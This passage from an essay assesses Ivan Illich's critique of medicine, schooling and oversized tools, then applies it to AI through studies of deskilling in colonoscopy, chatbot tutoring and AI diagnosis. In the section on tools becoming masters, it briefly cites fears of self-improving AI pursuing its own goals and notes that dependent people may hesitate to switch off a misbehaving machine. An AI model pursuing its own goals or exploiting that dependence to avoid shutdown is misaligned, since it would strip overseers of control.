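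Researchers can measure parts of the social claim. Sarah Cross and Haider Warraich found in 2019 that, among Americans who died of natural causes, the share dying in hospital fell from 39.7 per cent in 2003 to 29.8 per cent in 2017, while the share dying at home rose from 23.8 to 30.7 per cent, overtaking the hospital share. Illich described the opposite trend. Hospices helped with much of this shift, though, and he might have replied that professionals had simply moved their care of the dying into the home.

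The overall effect of medicine or schooling is harder to measure. Illich had already argued that medicine's social harms could not be added up, and in *Medical Nemesis* he extended the argument to every industry. Official statistics count operations and graduates but leave out what people do for themselves, so they cannot show whether health or learning is improving overall. Illich concluded, "Only political judgment can assess the balance."

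This protects the theory from contrary statistics, but if nobody can add up the social and cultural harms, nobody can show that they outweigh nine years of life. Some benefits are also hard to count, such as relief from fear or the better mood of the people who won Oregon's lottery. Navarro (1975), in *The Industrialization of Fetishism or the Fetishism of Industrialization*, complained that Illich judged medicine almost entirely by whether it cured people. Most illness in rich countries is now chronic, and the limited evidence suggested that good care could reduce disability and discomfort even where there was no cure. A society may still reasonably decide that medicine has taken over too much of life, but that political choice would not show that medicine crossed a watershed in 1955.

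In *Medical Nemesis* Illich also distinguishes counterproductivity from declining marginal utility. The RAND families who got little from their extra care illustrate declining marginal utility. To show counterproductivity, Illich would need evidence that medical care was leaving people less healthy overall, counting the health they could have maintained themselves.

### Does more schooling still teach anything?

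Schooling is easier to assess, because researchers can test whether pupils learn. Illich made little use of such research. Marcela Gajardo, quoted in infed's *Ivan Illich*, says his writings on education rested essentially on intuition.

Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. The difficulty in such research is that clever children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would credit schools with intelligence that the pupils brought with them. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used studies of three designs:

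| Design | IQ points gained per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The results from changes in the law matter most here because they come from pupils whom the state compelled to stay in school, the practice Illich thought futile. Those pupils gained about two IQ points for each extra year, and some of the gains lasted into old age. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that less than four years of school is worse than none, at least for ability. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether the gains from successive years add up or shrink, so their average does not show at what point further schooling starts to help less. IQ tests also don't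 measure whether a person has become more willing to learn without a teacher.

Illich's argument about credentials holds up better. In *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues found that 67 per cent of American job advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, although only 16 per cent of the people doing the job had one. The work had not changed enough to explain the gap. Employers were using the degree as a filter, which shut out people who could evidently do the job.

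Damon Clark and Paco Martorell found a limit to this in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014). They compared pupils who barely passed their school-leaving exam with pupils who barely failed. The two groups knew about the same amount, but those who passed were much more likely to have a diploma. Both groups went on to earn nearly the same. Employers do not seem to pay for the diploma itself, at least at the high school level.

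The gap between schooling and learning is widest in poor countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2018* describes tests in which about three-quarters of third-grade pupils in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not understand a simple sentence about a dog called Puppy, and half of fifth-grade pupils in rural India could not subtract 17 from 46. Illich had warned that people would confuse attendance with education, as governments did when they celebrated rising enrolment. But these schools mostly suffer from absent teachers and lessons pitched too high for the class. They never delivered much benefit, which is a different problem from growing too large after delivering it.

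### Size or ownership?

Marxist critics agreed with Illich that these institutions did harm but thought he was wrong about the cause. Herbert Gintis, an American economist, replied to *Deschooling Society* in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 1972, before *Tools for Conviviality* came out. Illich had blamed schools and other institutions for training people to want packaged goods and services. Gintis argued that people seek satisfaction in consumption because they have no control over their work, and that schools prepare them for that work by getting them used to hierarchy and external rewards. He concluded that closing the schools would not free anybody while the economy still needed obedient workers.

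Navarro, who taught at Johns Hopkins University, made the same case about medicine. Illich thought medical bureaucracies created the demand for their services, but Navarro thought they merely administered a demand that capitalism had already created. He argued that the corporate class, not doctors, dominated the institutions that paid for medicine and trained its staff, and that the profession lost when its interests conflicted with those of the corporate class. For example, Britain passed national health insurance in 1911 despite doctors' opposition. Navarro concluded that abolishing medical licences would leave the corporate class's power intact. He compared Illich's emphasis on self-reliance to the free-market economics of Milton Friedman and the speeches of Richard Nixon.

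Cleaver, also a Marxist, was less hostile. In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, he noted that Illich criticises industrialism where Marxists of Cleaver's own school criticise capitalism, but he thought the two projects were similar enough for a useful debate.

Illich had an answer in *Tools for Conviviality*, where he says that some tools are destructive "no matter who owns them", whether the owner is the Mafia, a foreign company, the state or a workers' commune. His examples include networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems. He argues that anyone who condemns the Ford Motor Company only for making Ford rich encourages the belief that the same factory could make the public rich. For him, the first question is whether anybody can control the tool in the public interest, and ownership matters only if somebody can.

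The Soviet Union seems to support Illich. By his figures in *Medical Nemesis*, the number of doctors and hospital days per person roughly doubled between 1960 and 1972. The state owned the whole system, yet men's life expectancy fell by several years between the mid-1960s and 1980. The case shows that public ownership and more medicine did not guarantee better health, but it does not show that Soviet doctors did harm, because heavy drinking was probably a major cause of the decline. Nor does it refute Navarro, because he held that the Soviet Communist Party had become a dominant class once it put output ahead of workers' control. That may well be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can find a ruling class behind any large institution that fails.

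Comparisons among rich countries support the critics. The United States spends about 18 per cent of its national income on health care and Britain about 11 per cent, yet Britons live about two years longer. Diet, guns and drugs explain part of the difference, but who pays for care and who profits from it presumably affect how much good the money does. Illich partly conceded this when he wrote that capitalism could produce the same dependence on doctors at a much higher social cost. Size and ownership are compatible explanations, because a bigger institution moves further along the invented curve, while ownership can change the curve's height and where it peaks. Illich's argument requires every such curve to turn down eventually, and he makes a better case for this with roads than with hospitals.

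### Illich's forecasts

Illich also made predictions, and most of them failed. The only one with a firm date concerns food. Illich wrote in 1973 that population growth and the failure of the green revolution (the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries) guaranteed that "feeding people now will escalate starvation by 1985". Ethiopia did suffer a famine between 1983 and 1985 that killed at least 400,000 people, but war and government policy contributed greatly to it. Across the developing world, the share of people who were undernourished fell from more than a third around 1970 to about a fifth around 1990, by estimates of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Illich thought that only giving up industrial expansion could bring food and population into balance, but poor countries went on industrialising, and the number of births per woman worldwide has since roughly halved.

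He was wrong about schools as well. He wrote in the same book that new ways of mass-producing education were about to replace traditional school systems in both rich and poor countries. Instead, the traditional systems expanded. Worldwide enrolment in higher education has risen from about 10% of the relevant age group in 1970 to over 40%.

Illich's largest prediction was that growth would "grind to a halt". He expected that in the very near future an unforeseen event, like the Wall Street Crash, would make people lose confidence in all the major institutions at once, almost overnight. The oil crisis of October 1973 looked like such an event and caused a deep recession, but growth then resumed, as it did after the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. The world economy is now more than four times as large as it was when he wrote.

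The loss of confidence did come, but it took decades. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system fell from 80 per cent in 1975 to 34 per cent in 2023. For public schools, it fell from 58 per cent in 1973 to 26 per cent in 2023. Illich expected institutions to collapse once people stopped believing in them, yet American health care more than doubled its share of the economy while confidence in it fell. His idea of radical monopoly explains this better than his forecast does, because patients who distrust hospitals still have nowhere else to get a broken hip treated.

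## What does the argument imply for technology that is still being scaled?

Illich wanted people to apply his theory to tools that were still growing, because he thought size made them harder to control. He wrote in *Tools for Conviviality* that beyond certain bounds, "tools escape political control". Several recent writers believe artificial intelligence is heading for those bounds or has passed them.

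### Master and executioner

Illich warned that a tool can outgrow its user's control, "first to become his master and finally to become his executioner". The plough, one of his examples, makes a man lord of a garden but can also make him a refugee from a dust bowl. A plough has no aims of its own, and the soil blows away because farmers who depend on ploughing keep doing it.

Illich distinguished two ranges in a tool's growth. In the lower range, machines extend what people can do, and the users make the decisions and can take responsibility for them. In the higher range, machines replace what people do. The operator and the client both have fewer choices and must adapt to what the machine requires. This can happen without anyone intending it, as can a radical monopoly.

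Bigger tools also give power to fewer people. There are always fewer crane operators than people pushing wheelbarrows, and Illich thought switches concentrated control better than whips had. He noted that on a Guatemalan building site, only the engineer had air conditioning, and only the engineer's time seemed valuable enough to justify a flight to the capital.

Many warnings about advanced AI describe a different danger from Illich's. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite authors who think machines able to improve themselves and pursue their own goals would probably cause human extinction. Illich's danger could arise from a machine that obeys every instruction. A hospital might rely on an accurate diagnostic program until nobody on the staff could check its answers or manage without it. The two dangers can combine, since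 people who depend on a machine will hesitate to switch it off even if it starts to behave badly.

Illich said little about computers in 1973, but he expected that people would soon let computers decide what the growth of tools required. He thought overconfidence in "better knowledge" was self-fulfilling because people first stop trusting their own judgement and then want somebody to tell them the truth about what they already know.

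### Limits set by citizens

Illich's remedy began with what he called counterfoil research. He complained that most researchers were either looking for better products or working out how to protect people so that they could go on consuming. Counterfoil researchers would look for the first signs that a tool was becoming destructive and design tools that left people freer. They would also work out which groups a tool hurt first and help their members recognise a common interest. He suggested simulating speed limits to find out who would gain if Calcutta's traffic kept to 10 miles an hour, or what Peru's military would lose if the whole country kept to 20.

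Illich thought scientists could help locate the point where disaster begins, but a community had to choose the narrower limits within which it wanted to live. He expected experts to confuse the two and set standards just below the level at which people complained too loudly. He also did not trust a closed profession to restrain itself. His harshest example was the Nazi doctors who found out how long an average person could survive torture but learned nothing about what anyone would tolerate.

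Illich feared that frightened citizens would hand over their future to "technocratic caretakers", who would let every kind of growth continue to the brink of destruction. People would survive, but in a "plastic bubble" that made survival less and less worth having. This fear set him apart from other environmental critics. Dougald Hine (2025), in *Tidens Tecken English*, recalls that when *The Limits to Growth* prompted debate about quantitative limits, Illich urged audiences to look beyond such figures because they strengthened the case for rule by experts.

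Illich preferred ordinary law and politics. He pointed out that most constitutions do not stop a legislature from capping productivity, efficiency or professional monopoly. Courts also formally treat a citizen and a corporation as equals, and the citizen can object to a particular harm without having a theory of the good society. Illich admitted that most judges, legislators and plaintiffs wanted more growth, but he thought people could use the same procedures to limit it.

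Illich also did not think that voters had to agree on an ideology. Childless taxpayers, parents who preferred religious schools and opponents of compulsory attendance could together form a majority for limiting schools. But he expected that in normal times such a vote would only trim the schools and make their survival more legitimate. He counted on a general crisis to turn separate complaints into a change of direction, so his political remedy depends heavily on his failed forecast of collapse.

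### From tools to systems

Illich came to doubt the remedy. David Cayley reports in *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* that by the 1980s Illich believed an age of systems was replacing an age of tools that had begun in about the twelfth century. A carpenter can put down a hammer and walk away, but the operator of a system becomes one of its parts. Illich told Cayley that the computer "cannot be conceptualized as a tool" in the old sense. Robert (2023), in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking*, explains that in the 1970s Illich had treated tools as a permanent feature of history, and only later decided that the idea of a tool had a beginning and an end.

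This undermines Illich's 1973 argument, which depends on citizens being able to stand back from a tool, compare its results with its purpose and vote for a limit. People inside a system may have no independent standard to judge it by. Illich told Cayley, in a conversation published in 1992 and quoted in *Imagination lost* (Leão, 2023), that he had once believed in "a true flipping in consciousness" but feared that many of his reasons for believing in it had changed.

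Leão adds a third watershed, which a society crosses when it no longer recognises the damage as damage and treats more technology as the cure. His examples are cars and energy, not AI. He thinks people can see electric cars as a solution only if they already see themselves as beings who need transport.

The idea is difficult to test, because anybody who denies that society has crossed the third watershed can be accused of having lost the ability to notice it. The example of electric cars is also weak. Most of their supporters want to reduce emissions, and some also campaign for cycle lanes. These campaigners can evidently imagine other ways to travel, even if they have not yet persuaded enough other people.

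### Illich's readers on AI

Josh Brake, an engineering professor, asks in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI* whether a chatbot could count as a convivial tool. He grants that people who have never learned to code can now turn an idea into a working program, but he compares the process to an assembly line, in which the user puts in raw material, turns a crank and waits. The user can make more and more things without becoming any more capable, and old skills waste away.

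The chatbot fits Illich's definition of a convivial tool fairly well. Like a telephone, it can be used without a certificate and for the user's own purposes. Neither teaches its users much. The important difference is that a caller decides what to say, whereas a chatbot can supply the words and even suggest the purpose. Brake sees some hope in software that people run themselves, as he does on a $100 computer in his attic. He thinks AI would need to become easier to understand and modify, and probably narrower in scope, before it could be convivial.

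L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter named after Illich's book, starts from Illich's later work. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), he argues that AI is an environment, and that careful use gives little protection because AI changes how users perceive and judge things. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal. One reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. Sacasas recommends training one's perception through a form of asceticism, which is closer to a spiritual discipline than to the legal limits Illich proposed in 1973.

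His earlier essay *Render Unto the Machine* is closer to *Tools for Conviviality*. In it he argues that AI easily replaces people in work that institutions had already made mechanical, such as formulaic reports and scripted customer service. On this view, schools and offices did much of the damage before AI arrived.

O'Neill and colleagues make the most political proposal. They want governments to treat AI as a commons, cap the resources it uses, and favour tool-like systems that enhance people's autonomy rather than agents that act by themselves. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026) applies the idea of radical monopoly to a single product, software that translates sign language. It warns that software meant to include deaf people could isolate them if, for example, hospitals and schools bought it and stopped paying interpreters. This is a forecast, but researchers could check it by counting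 interpreters.

### When the AI is switched off

A few researchers have measured what people can do after they lose AI help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

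*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk told reporters that this was a surprise and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI. But the study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

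Other results are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with such software performed better in their later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about research by Okumura and colleagues, calls the findings reassuring.

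Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, their patients might still be better off. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software raised detection to 34.4 per cent whenever doctors used it. A doctor who used it for half of all patients would average 28.4 per cent, the same as before it arrived, and the average would rise with the share of patients it was used for. The obvious remedy for the lost skill would therefore be to use the software for every patient, and the hospital could then hardly manage without it. A radical monopoly might begin this way, though in this example patients would benefit from it.

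Randomised trials consistently show that doctors find more adenomas while the software is running, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Nobody yet knows whether this reduces deaths from bowel cancer, since many of the extra polyps are tiny.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported the best experiment in schools in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor built on the same model. The researchers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes and told it to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

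| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, and did not realise that they had learned less. If the purpose of practice is to learn, the tool worked against its purpose for these pupils, in almost exactly Illich's sense. The tutor used the same underlying model and avoided this harm, so the model's power cannot have been the whole cause. But the tutor's very large advantage in practice also disappeared in the exam. A school that judged either product by practice scores would have thought it a great success.

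The possible benefits of AI are large too. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases correctly, and doctors who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Simulated patients are easier to deal with than real ones, but even a much smaller advantage would be worth having where patients often wait months for a doctor.

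None of these studies can show where the second watershed lies for society. People can lose a skill without being worse off, as most sailors did when they stopped navigating by the stars. The loss matters if the tool may fail, if its owner may raise the price, or if people need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. The studies also lasted months at most, whereas cars took decades to move homes away from shops. Microsoft compared the AI with doctors, so its results do not show how well doctors would diagnose after years of relying on it.

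A longer study could come closer to counterfoil research. Hospitals could switch off their diagnostic software on randomly chosen days, with safeguards for patients, and publish the doctors' unaided results every year. If those results worsened while patients' health improved, citizens would at least know that they were giving up some of their doctors' unaided skill for better health.

### Can anyone find the threshold in advance?

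David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is expensive. Illich's own example shows how hard it is to recognize harm early. He identified medicine's second watershed almost twenty years after he thought it had happened, and later evidence suggests that he was mistaken about medicine as a whole.

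Illich could reply that people do not need to find the exact point where a tool's harm outweighs its benefit. They can watch for the disappearance of alternatives, which may begin earlier. This is useful advice, but following it would also have meant worrying about electric light and piped water, because nearly every successful tool makes people dependent on it. Dependence indicates how much harm a mistake would do, but not whether anyone has made one.

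Lawmakers also need a measurable quantity to limit. Illich could name a speed for transport. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the size of a model or the computing power used to train it, but O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem halves in size every three months. At that rate, a model one-sixteenth as large could solve the same problem a year later, so a fixed cap on size would not limit capability for long.

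Another objection is that AI has no single purpose for growth to defeat. A road network is for getting about, but people use the same chatbot to write letters, practise algebra and look for bugs in software. Each use has its own purpose, though, and the Turkish experiment shows that researchers can test one use at a time. AI may be well past the second watershed in homework but have barely reached the first in another field, in which case a single verdict on AI would be unhelpful. Illich would probably add that some harms, such as a general loss of confidence in one's own judgement, arise across all uses. The other threats he describes, including the concentration of power, do not depend on a tool's purpose.

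Falling prices answer some of Illich's worries better than others. If a good diagnosis costs almost nothing, a villager without a doctor may gain far more than a city patient, as China's villagers did from basic medicine. That weakens the claim that powerful tools mainly serve a privileged few. But low prices do not prevent radical monopoly, and they may speed it up, because an employer has less reason to keep paying people for what software does cheaply. Low prices also give users no control over the few companies that train the largest models.

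Stopping growth too early does harm, as does stopping too late. On the invented curve, an institution that stops two units short of the peak loses exactly as much as one that goes two units past it, so the curve alone gives no reason for caution. Caution might be justified because a society can usually resume growth after a pause, but may struggle to recover skills and alternatives that have disappeared.

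Some losses from a pause are permanent too, because patients die while they wait for a better treatment. If doctors had followed Illich's mistaken advice on blood pressure drugs, many people would have died of preventable strokes.
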